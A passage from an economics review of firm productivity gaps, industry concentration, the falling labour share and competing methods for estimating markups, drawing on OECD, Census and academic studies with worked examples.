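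Renting technology does not seem to help laggards catch up. Catch-up is slightly slower in industries that buy more IT services, even though cloud computing lets small firms pay for computing as they use it. Berlingieri and colleagues suggest that firms need some equipment and skills of their own before rented services are much use to them, and note that the gap in cloud use between large and small firms has grown over time.

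### Do the estimates add up?

The equation has a consequence that one can check. If laggards and the frontier eventually grow at the same rate, the gap between them settles at

gap* = c / (β₁ + β₂X)

where c depends on how fast the frontier advances and how much of that advance passes straight through to laggards. Slower catch-up means a wider permanent gap. Digital-intensive industries should therefore have more dispersion, and they do. The log difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles is larger there by 29 log points for labour productivity and 15 for MFP.

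The sizes do not match so well. The estimated catch-up rate for MFP in digital industries is little more than half the rate elsewhere, so if nothing else differed, the permanent gap would be about 80% larger in log terms. That would add well over 100 log points to the gap between the top 10% and firms between the 10th and 40th percentiles. The most likely reason is that much of the measured catch-up is recovery from bad years, a weakness the Orbis estimates share. The study tries to reduce this problem by measuring growth over periods of up to five years and using the gap three years earlier. Neither change alters the main results, though some firms may need longer than that to recover.

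Conditions in each country also seem to affect how fast lagging firms catch up. In countries with average direct government funding of business research, the estimated MFP catch-up rate was about 0.058 lower in digital industries than in others. Where funding was one standard deviation higher, this shortfall was half as large. A wider gap between small and large firms' interest rates went with slower catch-up in digital industries, and a better match between workers' education and their jobs went with faster catch-up almost everywhere. An earlier OECD version, *Laggard firms, technology diffusion and its structural and policy determinants*, recommends skills, finance and research support on this basis. However, these are comparisons among 11 or 12 countries, and countries that fund more research differ in many other ways.

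The study also lets the catch-up rate vary by year and finds that it declined over the period. This result agrees with the Orbis estimates and comes from records that include the smallest firms, so the evidence for the decline is stronger than the evidence for its cause.

### Europe after 2014: a gap that narrowed

The evidence that the gap grew steadily is weaker for the 2010s. The Competitiveness Research Network, or CompNet, is a group of central banks, statistical offices and institutes that also runs the same program on each country's records. CompNet's *Firm Productivity Report* (2025) compares the top 10% of firms by labour productivity with the bottom 10% in ten European countries from 2010 to 2021. The gap was widest around 2012 and narrowed between 2015 and 2018 as the weakest firms gained ground. In 2020 the pandemic hit those firms much harder than the leaders, widening the gap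 again. In 2021 both groups recovered only part of what they had lost.

This is the clearest evidence against continuous divergence. It still supports the claim that changes in the gap come mainly from the bottom of the distribution, since laggards' productivity moved most both when the gap closed and when it reopened, while frontier firms' productivity was much steadier. However, a single shock as unusual as the pandemic is a poor guide to a trend, and the gap had narrowed only modestly before it.

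CompNet's figures for the size of the gap are less reliable than its account of the timing. It reports that frontier firms in 2021 had 3.2 times the labour productivity of laggards, 1.7 times as many employees and 33 times the value added. But those productivity and employment ratios imply only about 5.4 times the value added. Dividing 33 by 1.7 gives a productivity ratio of about 20, close to the 16 implied by the MultiProd figures for the same two groups. The published 3.2 was probably calculated from logarithms, so CompNet's ranking of countries, with Lithuania at 8.2 and Switzerland at 1.9, is hard to interpret.

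### American plants and the slower movement of workers

American official records are the most detailed, and they point to an explanation unrelated to copying. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018) examined two possible causes of the long decline in job reallocation, which is the number of jobs that growing businesses create plus the number that shrinking ones destroy, as a share of employment. Businesses might be facing smaller changes in their own circumstances, and so have less reason to hire or fire, or they might be reacting less to changes that are as large as ever.

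To find out, they matched 2 million yearly observations of manufacturing plants between 1981 and 2010 to the Census Bureau's register of all private employers outside farming. They then extended the analysis to the whole economy with data on revenue per worker from the late 1990s. Dispersion had risen in both MFP and revenue per worker, which ruled out the first explanation. But the link between a business's productivity and its subsequent growth had weakened. After 2000, the growth of young high-tech firms in manufacturing responded to their productivity only about half as strongly as at the 1990s peak, and across the economy about two thirds as strongly.

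The productivity gap can widen because firms' hiring responds less to their productivity. A firm that finds a better way of working would normally hire until its revenue per worker fell back towards the industry's level. If hiring becomes costlier or riskier, the firm stays small and its revenue per worker stays high, while weak firms keep workers they would otherwise have lost. Measured dispersion then rises even though no firm has become better or worse at its work, or slower at copying others. The remedy would be to help workers move to good firms rather than to help weak firms adopt better methods.

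Decker and colleagues estimated the effect of the change in responsiveness by calculating what productivity would have been without it. In high-tech manufacturing, stronger responses added as much as half a log point a year to productivity growth by the late 1990s. By 2010, weaker responses subtracted as much as two log points a year, a very large effect for one mechanism. The published version, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), more cautiously describes the evidence of a drag on aggregate productivity as suggestive.

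Reallocation can fall for good reasons. Before 2000 the decline in American reallocation came largely from retail, where national chains replaced single-store businesses. The chains' stores were about 30 log points more productive than the businesses they displaced and opened or closed far less often, so reallocation fell as productivity rose. Changes in the age of firms, including those caused by fewer start-ups, account for only about a quarter of the decline in reallocation.

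European evidence on this point is thinner. CompNet found that firms in the euro area expand after a good productivity shock more readily than they shrink after a bad one, and that they respond less to shocks during recessions. Dutch firms adjusted more flexibly than French ones. These comparisons are between countries and phases of the business cycle, so they do not establish that European firms have become less responsive over the decades, as American ones have.

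### The official dispersion series

The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now regularly publish dispersion figures as the Dispersion Statistics on Productivity. The manufacturing series covers 86 industries from 1987 to 2021 (BLS 2024). It measures individual plants, not whole firms, and uses gross output per hour, which includes the value of purchased materials. The table shows how many times as productive the plant at the 75th percentile is as the plant at the 25th in the average industry. The weighted figures give more weight to plants with more hours or inputs.

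| | 1987 | 2000 | 2007 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, all plants equal | 2.34 | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| Output per hour, weighted | 2.13 | 2.33 | 2.41 | 2.55 |
| MFP, all plants equal | 1.59 | 1.63 | 1.69 | 1.70 |
| MFP, weighted | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.62 | 1.63 |

Dispersion rose on every measure, but the timing does not fit the slowdown. In log terms, half of the increase in the weighted dispersion of output per hour had happened by 2000, a period that included the productivity boom of the late 1990s. The dispersion of MFP has hardly changed since 2008, so the rise in the dispersion of output per hour since then probably owes more to differences in equipment and purchased materials than to differences in efficiency. Short-run changes mean little because the sample of plants rotates. For example, the unweighted dispersion of output per hour dropped sharply in 2019 and returned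 to its earlier level the next year.

Individual industries can contradict the simple story that a wider gap between firms goes with weaker productivity growth. In beverages, the MFP ratio rose from about 2 in 1987 to around 3 for much of the 2000s, and the industry's MFP grew by more than a quarter between 1987 and 2005. The ratio then fell back towards 2, and MFP fell by about 16% between 2013 and 2020.

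The ratio of the 75th to the 25th percentile covers only the middle half of plants, so it doesn't show which end of the distribution moved. The Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* also includes the ranges from the 90th to the 99th percentile and from the 1st to the 10th, which would test the European finding on American data. The latest release, on 30 September 2025, added retail. BLS's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity in the Retail Trade Sector* (2025) covers both stores and firms in 27 industries, every five years from 1987 to 2017. It also reports how much of the dispersion is between stores of the same company, which is useful because national chains have transformed retail.

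### When a wider gap comes before growth

A growing gap may also be an early stage of progress. Michael Gort and Steven Klepper argued in 1982 that a major innovation first attracts many new firms, which try different ways of using it. Some succeed and many fail, so productivity varies more between firms. Later the successful firms grow, the unsuccessful ones close, and productivity rises across the industry.

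Foster, Grim and colleagues (2021), in *Innovation, Productivity Dispersion, and Productivity Growth*, tested this on Census Bureau records of about 6 million American firms a year. They compared slow-moving changes within detailed industries, after removing changes common to all industries at a given time. After a surge of new firms, productivity dispersion widened and productivity growth slowed briefly. Dispersion then fell and growth picked up. The pattern was stronger in high-tech industries, and in the boom of the late 1990s much of the productivity gain came from market share moving to the more productive firms.

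The productivity gap since 2000 does not fit the experimental middle stage of a digital revolution. That stage should begin with more firms entering, but after 2000 fewer high-tech firms entered, while dispersion kept rising and growth stayed low. Foster and colleagues are also reluctant to blame the slowdown on a shortage of innovation, which by the same logic should have reduced dispersion. Lower entry, rising dispersion and low growth fit better with slower diffusion or with the rising frictions that Decker and colleagues describe.

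*Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework* (2026) describes a European policy debate that often centres on the divide between highly productive frontier firms and a long tail of weaker ones. The OECD's 2024 review reports research that compared changes in productivity dispersion with productivity growth over the following years. Where the most productive firms pulled away from the rest, aggregate growth tended to be faster afterwards, apparently because successful innovators were driving the change. Where the least productive firms fell further behind, growth was slower afterwards, which the researchers link to weaker diffusion.

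The review also found that small and micro firms had lost ground to larger ones in both manufacturing and services. Old micro firms fell behind as well as young ones, so the youth of many laggards cannot fully explain the widening gap.

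## Sales concentration and the labour share

A productivity gap between firms has larger consequences when customers move to the more productive ones. In the United States since the early 1980s, the largest firms have taken a growing share of their industries' sales while the labour share has fallen. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that both trends arise because sales are moving to the most productive firms in each industry, which pay out a smaller part of their value added as wages.

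### How the labour share can fall when no firm changes

Of the two bakeries competing on the same street, the well-run one spends 50% of its value added on wages and the other spends 75%. If each produces half of the street's value added, workers receive 62.5% of the total. If customers then move until the well-run bakery produces 80%, workers receive 55%, although both bakeries pay the same wages, charge the same prices and work in the same way as before. The labour share would also fall if the station bakery grew, because it too spends 50% on wages. A lower labour share therefore does not prove that the growing firms are the efficient ones.

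In the model, a firm that hires at the going wage and maximises its profit has

labour share = α / m

where m is its markup and α is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labour. If α is 0.66, a firm with a markup of 1.1 pays out 60% of its value added and a firm with a markup of 1.5 pays out 44%. Productive firms grow large because they can charge less than their rivals. They also tend to have higher markups, because buyers who already pay a low price react less to small price differences, and the firm need pass on only part of its cost advantage. Even if every firm had the same markup, large firms would have lower labour shares as long as each firm needed some fixed staff, such as a head office.

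Tougher competition, for example from globalisation or online price comparison, can start the process by making it harder for high-cost firms to survive. The weakest close and their customers go to the best firms. But competition also lowers each surviving firm's markup, which raises that firm's labour share. The total labour share falls only if the shift of sales between firms outweighs this effect, and whether it does depends on how unequal firms are to begin with. If productivity follows a Pareto distribution, as such models usually assume, the two effects cancel exactly. The labour share falls only if the distribution is more skewed than that, so theory alone does not determine whether tougher competition lowers it.

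Besides competition, network effects and technology with large fixed costs can concentrate sales by favouring a single firm. A service such as Facebook becomes more useful as more people join, and Walmart could spread its spending on tracking stock over far more stores than a small chain could.

### What the US Economic Census recorded

The US Economic Census surveys all business establishments in the sectors it covers every five years. Autor and colleagues used the rounds from 1982 to 2012 for manufacturing, retail, wholesale, services, utilities and transport, and finance, which make up about 80% of employment and GDP. Their data for finance and for utilities and transport start in 1992. The researchers divided these sectors into 676 narrow industries and counted all of a company's establishments in one industry as one firm. Only the manufacturing records include value added, so for the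 other sectors they measured the labour share more crudely, as payroll divided by sales.

Sales became more concentrated in all six sectors between 1982 and 2012. The four largest firms' share of sales in an average industry rose by about 14 percentage points in retail, about 6 in manufacturing, and between 4 and 5 in wholesale and services. Employment concentration rose less, because leading firms gained sales with relatively few extra workers, much as frontier firms did in Orbis. Amazon's spread across many industries is unusual. The largest firm in an industry was active in 13 other industries on average in 1982, but in fewer than nine by 2012.

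To test whether concentration and the labour share moved together, Autor and colleagues estimated

ΔS(j,t) = β × ΔC(j,t) + τ(t) + u(j,t)

Here ΔS is the five-year change in industry j's labour share, ΔC is the change in its concentration, τ captures anything that affected all industries in the same five years, and u is everything else. In manufacturing β was −0.148, so the labour share fell about 1.5 points more in an industry where the top four firms gained 10 points of market share than in one where they gained none. The link was negative in all six sectors, almost twice as strong in high-tech industries, and generally stronger in later years. It barely changed after controlling for imports or for how much capital an industry used at the start.

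One weakness is that sales enter both sides of the regression. When the largest firm in an industry has a good year, its sales rise faster than its payroll, so concentration rises and the labour share falls without any lasting change. A single good year matters less over a decade, but with ten-year changes the estimate for all sectors combined shrinks only from −0.077 to −0.060. Temporary good years are therefore unlikely to explain most of the link.

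Autor and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how far the labour share would have fallen if concentration had not risen. Outside finance, payroll fell by 1.86 percentage points as a share of sales, and rising concentration accounts for about half of that fall (0.97 points). In manufacturing, it accounts for about a tenth of the fall over the whole period and a third of the fall after 1997. Autor and colleagues describe these figures as highly speculative.

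### Shifts between firms and changes inside them

The central claim is that the labour share fell because business moved between firms. Autor and colleagues tested it by writing the labour share of an industry or sector as

S = S̄ + Σ (wᵢ − w̄)(Sᵢ − S̄)

Here Sᵢ is firm i's labour share, S̄ is the simple average of all firms' labour shares, wᵢ is firm i's share of total value added, and w̄ is the average of those shares. The sum is negative when large firms have low labour shares.

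On the bakers' street, S̄ is 62.5% both before and after customers move. The sum starts at zero, because the bakeries are equally large, and becomes (0.8 − 0.5)(50 − 62.5) + (0.2 − 0.5)(75 − 62.5) = −7.5 points, so the whole fall comes from reallocation. If competition also forces both bakeries to cut their prices, and this raises each one's labour share by 2 points, the simple average adds 2 points, reallocation still subtracts 7.5, and the street's labour share falls by 5.5 points.

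In American manufacturing, payroll fell from about 41% of value added in 1982 to about 25% in 2012, a drop of 16.1 percentage points. Reallocation among surviving firms, toward those with lower labour shares, contributed 13.2 points, and a fall in the average survivor's labour share contributed 2.9. Firms that closed had high labour shares, but so did the new firms that replaced them, so the two effects cancelled. When Autor and colleagues added benefits such as health insurance to payroll, the average survivor's labour share hardly changed over the period.

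The table gives the same calculation for payroll as a share of sales, in percentage points.

| Sector | Average surviving firm | Reallocation among survivors | Entry and exit | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 1982–2012 | −1.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −6.7 |
| Retail, 1982–2012 | +4.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Wholesale, 1982–2012 | +4.7 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Services, 1982–2012 | +1.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
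| Utilities and transport, 1992–2012 | +0.4 | −3.3 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
| Finance, 1992–2012 | +4.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | +3.3 |

Reallocation between firms lowered the ratio of payroll to sales in every sector, and outside manufacturing the average firm's ratio rose, as the model predicts when competition gets tougher. But the overall ratio barely changed in retail, wholesale and services, and it rose in finance, where the data are least reliable. The mechanism seems to operate widely, though on this measure it produced a large fall only in manufacturing. National accounts show clearer declines in the labour share in the other sectors, partly because the payroll-to-sales ratio also depends on how much firms buy from suppliers.

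The "reallocation" term can also include changes within a single firm. Suppose one giant firm produces half of an industry's value added and 99 small firms produce the rest. The giant automates and its labour share drops by 10 points, but its market share stays the same. The industry's labour share falls by 5 points. The simple average across the 100 firms falls by only 0.1 points, so the formula assigns the other 4.9 points to reallocation even though no business has moved between firms.

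Autor and colleagues checked this with older methods that give more weight to changes inside large firms. Reallocation remained important, but changes inside firms mattered more, mainly at the larger ones, and were associated with rising concentration. So the typical firm's labour share hardly fell, but some of the biggest firms started paying workers a smaller share of their income. That could reflect automation or higher prices.

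### Productivity where sales became concentrated

If sales are moving to more productive firms, productivity should grow faster in the industries where concentration rises most. In manufacturing, Autor and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13 between five-year changes in the top four firms' share of sales and growth in value added per worker. The correlation was 0.09 for patents per worker and 0.06 for MFP. Across all six sectors, the correlation for sales per worker was 0.16. They adjusted value added for each industry's own price changes, so a general rise in an industry's prices should not show up as productivity growth.

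The correlations are positive but very small. A correlation of 0.06 means that MFP growth accounts for less than 1% of the variation between industries in how much their concentration rose. These results are evidence against the idea that concentration usually accompanied stagnation, but they only weakly support the idea that rising efficiency drove it.

Moving sales to the most productive firms should have raised aggregate productivity growth, but growth slowed. Autor and colleagues suggest that slower diffusion of technology between firms may have offset the gain. Another possibility is that superstars are only slightly better than their rivals, so that a small advantage now wins a large market without adding much output. To look for slower diffusion, Autor and colleagues measured how quickly other inventors cite new patents. In industries where the proportion of citations arriving within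 five years fell by 10 percentage points, the top firms gained an extra 3.3 percentage points of market share. Patent citations cover only a small part of what firms copy from one another, but the result links concentration to the weaker catch-up by lagging firms in the OECD's studies.

### Other countries and earlier decades

If technology or globalisation explains the American pattern, other countries should show it too. The labour share fell in most of the 12 rich countries that Autor and colleagues examined, often in the same industries. They also applied their decomposition to the company accounts of manufacturers in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Portugal and Sweden over five-year periods in the 2000s. The labour share fell in all six countries, and reallocation contributed more than changes at the average firm. In CompNet data, rising concentration went with a falling labour share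 in 12 of 14 European countries, though most of the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

European concentration is harder to measure because many firms belong to groups that operate in several countries. In the OECD's *Industry concentration in Europe and North America* (2019), Bajgar, Berlingieri and co-authors first used official records from ten European economies and found that the largest 10% of firms increased their share of sales by 2 to 3 percentage points in the average industry between 2001 and 2012. They then combined subsidiaries into business groups, treated Europe as one market, and found that concentration rose by 4 to 8 points in Europe and North America between 2000 and 2014. It rose in about three out of four industries in each region. They also found that digital-intensive sectors did not drive the increase, which is a problem for any explanation that relies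 mainly on internet platforms.

The published version, Bajgar, Berlingieri and colleagues (2025), extends the national records to 12 European countries and again finds rising concentration on both continents. The European Commission's *Industry concentration and competition policy* (2021) reports a moderate rise in average concentration in Europe over two decades and a much larger increase in the proportion of highly concentrated industries.

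The American trend is also much older than the internet. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised a century of tax statistics that group corporations by size, and used them to estimate the share held by the largest. The top 1% of corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% in 2018. The share of the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale after that.

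These figures measure how much of the whole economy big companies account for, and Kwon and colleagues make no claim about market power. Even so, the figures weaken the argument that concentration by itself causes slow growth or a falling labour share. Concentration also rose through much of the twentieth century, when the labour share was fairly stable and, until the early 1970s, productivity grew quickly. Any explanation of the slow growth and falling labour share of the past few decades must therefore include something that was different about that period.

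The tax series ends in 2018 and the OECD series in 2014, too early to show whether concentration has affected the labour share since generative AI came into use.

### National chains and local markets

National concentration figures can be misleading when customers shop locally. If a supermarket chain opens a store in a town with one grocer, national concentration rises, but the town's shoppers have more choice. If the grocer then closes, the town again has one grocery shop, now owned by a larger company.

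Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen (2023), in *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales*, used the Economic Census to compare local and national concentration between 1992 and 2017. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of firms' squared market shares, scaled so that a monopoly scores 100 and a market split equally among four firms scores 25. They defined a local market as one industry in one county.

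| Herfindahl index | 1992 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, national | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Sales, local | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| Employment, national | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Employment, local | 33.3 | 31.0 |

Sales became more concentrated both nationally and locally. Local employment became less concentrated because jobs moved from manufacturing, where a few employers often dominate a county, to services, where many small employers compete. Within a given industry and county, employment generally became more concentrated. If each industry had kept its 1992 share of jobs, local employment concentration would have risen by about 9%. Instead, it fell by 5% or 7%, depending on the version of the paper.

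The effect on workers therefore depends on how easily they can change industry. A school leaver has more potential employers than in 1992, while an experienced machinist who wants to remain a machinist may have fewer. Contrary to the census result, Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and co-authors found that sales had become less concentrated locally. The census result is more reliable, because they used a commercial database with doubtful coverage of very small and very large firms.

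### "Good" and "bad" concentration

Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *From Good to Bad Concentration?*, accept that concentration rose and the labour share fell, but argue that the cause changed around 2000. Concentration is "good" in their terms if efficient firms win customers because buyers have become more sensitive to price or because technology rewards scale. It is "bad" if barriers keep competitors out. They begin with a simple model in which identical firms enter an industry until it no longer pays:

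N = M × Y / [(r + δ)κ + φ]

N is the number of firms, Y is the industry's yearly sales, and M is the part of the price left after direct costs. The cost of entry is κ, and the yearly fixed cost of staying open is φ. Multiplying κ by r + δ gives a yearly charge for interest and the risk of failure.

Suppose sales are €100 million, M is 20%, the cost of entry is €5 million, r + δ is 0.2 and φ is €1 million. Each firm must cover €2 million a year, so the industry has room for 10. If stronger competition halves M to 10%, only five firms survive. If M stays at 20% but new licensing rules raise the cost of entry to €15 million, each firm must cover €4 million, and the industry again has room for five. Concentration is the same in both cases, although competition is stronger in the first and weaker in the second.

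Because concentration alone cannot distinguish the two, Covarrubias and colleagues compared several other measures with what each theory predicts.

| | If leaders win through efficiency | If barriers protect them | United States after 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity in concentrating industries | Grows faster | Grows more slowly | No clear link |
| Prices in concentrating industries | Fall | Rise | Rise relative to costs |
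| Leaders' investment | Stable or higher | Lower | Lower |
| Leaders losing their position | More often, if buyers are more price-sensitive | Less often | Less often |

Before 2000, the results mostly fitted the efficiency theory. A 10% increase in the top four firms' share of sales was associated with multifactor productivity about 1.9% higher over five years. After 2000, the estimate was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. In narrower industries, prices showed almost no link with concentration before 2002. After that, a 10% rise in the top four's share was associated with prices about 1.6% higher, holding wages and labour productivity fixed. Firms therefore kept more of each sale, but customers did not necessarily pay more than before.

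Leading firms also became less likely to lose their position. In the 1980s, a firm among the four largest in its industry had about a 35% chance of dropping out of that group within five years. That chance rose to 40% during the dot-com boom and later fell to 25%. In Autor and colleagues' own data on listed companies, 82% of the 500 largest in 2015 had been in the top 500 five years earlier, compared with 66% in 2000. Barriers to entry could explain this, but so could a technology that gives large firms a lasting cost advantage.

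The evidence on investment is harder to reconcile with the view that leading firms lead because they are more efficient. Among listed companies, those with the highest market values in each industry spent 59% of their operating income on equipment, buildings and research in 1980–95 and 43% in 1996–2017. The share fell less, from 60% to 52%, among companies with the lowest values. Leading manufacturers invested more than their rivals when Chinese imports increased competition after 2001, which suggests that leaders invest less when they face less competition. According to Philippon's *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration* (2019), firms across the economy used to reinvest about 30 cents of each dollar of profit and now reinvest 20.

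Covarrubias and colleagues also question the link between concentration and productivity that Autor and colleagues found. In a narrow industry, the top four firms make about a third of all output. If one of them has a very successful year, the industry's productivity and concentration rise together, even if concentration makes no firm more efficient. Individual successes tend to average out in broader industries, where the positive link disappears after 2000. The objection is sound, though there are only 141 observations of broad industries for the later period. It also applies to the link between concentration and the labour share, although measuring that link over longer intervals reduced the estimate only modestly.

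Van Reenen (2019) gave the main reply in a discussion of a related paper, Gutiérrez and Philippon's *Fading Stars*. *Fading Stars* reports that America's leading companies have not grown much relative to the economy and that their contribution to productivity growth has shrunk. Van Reenen objected that these results come from listed companies, which employ only about 30% of American workers and report worldwide figures. Census records, which cover all employers, show that average firm size and concentration have risen. The superstar theory also requires only that business moves to leading firms, not that they improve faster than before. In the figures in *Fading Stars*, the contribution of that movement to productivity growth has increased.

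Van Reenen also asked how slower productivity growth at star firms could fit the OECD's finding that frontier firms pulled away from the rest. *Fading Stars* selects a few giant companies, mainly by market value, while the OECD's frontier firms are mostly small, which probably explains part of the discrepancy.

The other dispute is about Europe. Covarrubias and colleagues argue that technology cannot be the main cause, because European firms use the same technology, yet European profits and concentration have been roughly flat. Autor and colleagues reply that lax American enforcement cannot be the main cause either, because concentration and the labour share moved in the same direction in Europe as in the United States, even though European competition authorities have been stricter. Van Reenen agrees that competition policy needs modernising but doubts that it explains a worldwide trend.

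The OECD's group-level data support part of each argument. Between 2000 and 2014, the share of the eight largest groups in an average industry rose from 21.5% to 25.1% in Europe and from 30.3% to 38.4% in North America. A common force could explain a rise on both continents, but the North American increase was more than twice as large, so a domestic cause such as weaker competition could also have contributed. The Commission estimates that profitability also rose in Europe, whereas Covarrubias and colleagues report flat profits there.

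The objection to listed-company data does not apply to the price results, which use census concentration figures. But those results depend on a short period that includes the financial crisis, and Autor and colleagues cite research that found little connection between concentration and prices over longer periods. Covarrubias and colleagues also find little connection over the full period. Covarrubias and colleagues' case depends on the change after 2002, and on whether the higher margins since then reflect market power or the cost of software, research and brands, which firms must recover from each sale.

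## Market power or efficiency: what markup estimates show

Higher margins distort the measured productivity gap because Orbis records sales and costs but not prices. The station bakery looks more productive than its equally efficient competitor on the street because it charges more. A price rise can also look like productivity growth. If the station bakery raises the price of a loaf from €4 to €4.50 and sells the same number of loaves, its value added per worker rises by 17%, from €300 to €350. If enough frontier firms did the same, the gap would widen without any change in technology. To find out how much of the gap arose this way, economists estimate each firm's markup.

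### Working out a markup from company accounts

Company accounts do not show the cost of producing one more unit, so economists infer it from how much the firm spends on inputs. Suppose a firm buys V units of an input at price w, and makes Y units of output that sell at price P. One more unit of the input costs w and adds MP units of output, so one more unit of output costs w / MP. The output elasticity θ is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of the input, which means that θ = MP × V / Y. Substituting for MP gives

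marginal cost = wV / (θY)

markup = P / marginal cost = θ / (wV / PY)

The markup is therefore the input's output elasticity divided by the share of the firm's revenue spent on it. The derivation assumes that the firm minimises its costs, takes the input's price as given and can adjust the input freely within the year. It requires no assumptions about customers or competitors, so economists can apply it to a whole economy.

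For the bakeries, we can treat ingredients and labour as a single input. Using 1% more of both makes 1% more bread, so θ is 1. The station bakery spends €2,500 of its €4,000 daily revenue on this input, or 62.5%, so its markup is 1 / 0.625 = 1.6. The same calculation gives 1.2 for the ordinary bakery on the street and 1.5 for the well-run one, and all three markups are correct.

### The rise among listed American companies

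De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, applied the formula to the accounts of listed American companies from 1955 to 2016. They used cost of goods sold, which covers materials, production labour and energy, as the flexible input. They found that the average markup, weighted by sales, fell from 1.34 in the 1960s to 1.21 in 1980 and then rose to 1.61 in 2016.

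The estimated θ hardly changed over time, and using a constant value of 0.85 gave a similar result. At that value, a markup of 1.21 means that cost of goods sold is 70% of revenue, and a markup of 1.61 means that it is 53%. The rise in markups therefore comes mostly from a fall in cost of goods sold relative to revenue.

The median markup did not change, while the markup at the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. About a third of the increase in the average came from firms raising their own markups, and the rest came mainly from sales moving to firms whose markups were already high. This looks much like the productivity gap, in which the top firms improved while most others nearly stagnated. But the two measures describe different firms, because giant companies dominate the sales-weighted average markup, whereas the average frontier manufacturer in Orbis has 45 employees.

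### Which costs count as variable

Accounting rules determine what goes into cost of goods sold, and they do not always follow the economist's distinction between variable and fixed costs. Suppose a company has sales of €100 and spends €70 on cost of goods sold and €15 on overhead. It then replaces €10 of warehouse labour with €10 of software, which its accountants record as overhead. Its price and total costs stay the same, but its estimated markup rises from 0.85 / 0.70 = 1.21 to 0.85 / 0.60 = 1.42. Marginal cost has fallen if the software can handle extra orders at no extra cost, but if the software bill grows with sales, the true markup has not changed.

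De Loecker and colleagues acknowledge that overhead grew from 15% to 21% of total costs. But they find that profits after all costs, including overhead and capital, rose from about 1% of sales in 1980 to about 8% in 2016, so firms did more than recover their overhead. This is a good answer to the claim that overhead explains the whole rise in markups. It is less conclusive about market power, because the profit rate depends on an assumed cost of capital and leaves out the cost of intangible assets that never appear on a balance sheet.

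*Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes production-based markup estimates as residuals that include whatever the model and the data fail to capture. It reports that researchers using the same data find either a sharp rise in markups or no rise, depending on whether they treat labour or materials as the flexible input and how much they let the output elasticity θ vary between firms and over time.

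For example, wages make up 50% of costs at the well-run bakery and 60% at the ordinary one. If an economist assumes that both use the ordinary bakery's technology, with θ at 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for ingredients, the well-run bakery's estimated markup is 1.8 using labour and 1.2 using ingredients, while its true markup is 1.5. Under that assumption, estimates based on labour overstate the market power of a firm that has found a way to save labour.

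Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle (2026), in *Rising Markups or Changing Technology?*, measured how much such differences matter, using Census Bureau records of about 55,000 American manufacturing plants a year from 1972 to 2014. They chose materials as the flexible input because hiring and firing costs prevent firms from adjusting labour freely even over a year. The table shows the change in the sales-weighted average markup with θ estimated for broad industries and for detailed ones. In the Cobb-Douglas version, all plants in an industry share the same θ, while in the translog version θ also depends on each plant's mix of inputs.

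| How θ was estimated | 1977–2007 | 1977–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, broad industries, varying by year | +24% | +8% |
| Cobb-Douglas, detailed industries, varying by year | +6% | −4% |
| Translog, broad industries, constant over time | +36% | +23% |
| Translog, detailed industries, varying by year | −10% | −12% |

With detailed estimates, most or all of the rise in manufacturing markups disappears. Changes in four plant characteristics (capital intensity, computer use, diversification outside manufacturing and relative size) account for 43% to 73% of the growing gap between the broad and detailed estimates. This suggests that much of the apparent rise in markups reflects a change in technology.

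De Loecker and Eeckhout argue in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power* that output elasticities have not risen, and that markups rose because firms spent less of their revenue on variable inputs and sales moved between firms. This does not fully answer the objection, because Foster and colleagues find that the output elasticity of materials (θ) is lower at larger plants. Using an average elasticity for a broad industry therefore overstates the markups of the businesses that gained sales.

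### What revenue data can identify

Estimating θ requires data on how much firms produce, but company accounts give only revenue. Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Some unpleasant markup arithmetic*, showed that using revenue instead of output can make the formula useless. If the station bakery's markup of 1.6 maximises its profit, it must cut its price by about 0.375% to sell 1% more bread, so its revenue rises by only about 0.625%. An economist who uses this 0.625, the revenue elasticity, in place of θ gets 0.625 / 0.625 = 1. The result is 1 for every firm that maximises its profit, however much market power it has.

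De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Markup Estimation*, reply that the usual statistical methods do not recover the revenue elasticity. They produce a biased estimate of θ, and the bias is the same for all firms that share a technology. Suppose the estimate for the bakeries is 0.8 instead of 1. The markups would then be 1.28 for the station and 0.96 for the street. Both are too low, but the station's markup is still correctly a third higher than the street's. In their simulations of an economy with known markups, the estimates from revenue data had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. Accounts can therefore show how markups differ between firms and change over time, but not their average level. The argument depends on firms having similar technology, an assumption that Foster and colleagues question.

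### The missing observations

Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment with the same title as the original article, raise a simpler problem. The code behind the original results dropped every company-year with no figure for capital or overhead, which removed 27% of the observations, and the article did not mention this. American accounting rules do not require companies to report overhead separately, and Ford, Delta and UPS, among others, have not always done so. Such companies tend to have lower markups, and the gap has grown over time, so leaving them out makes the average markup rise faster.

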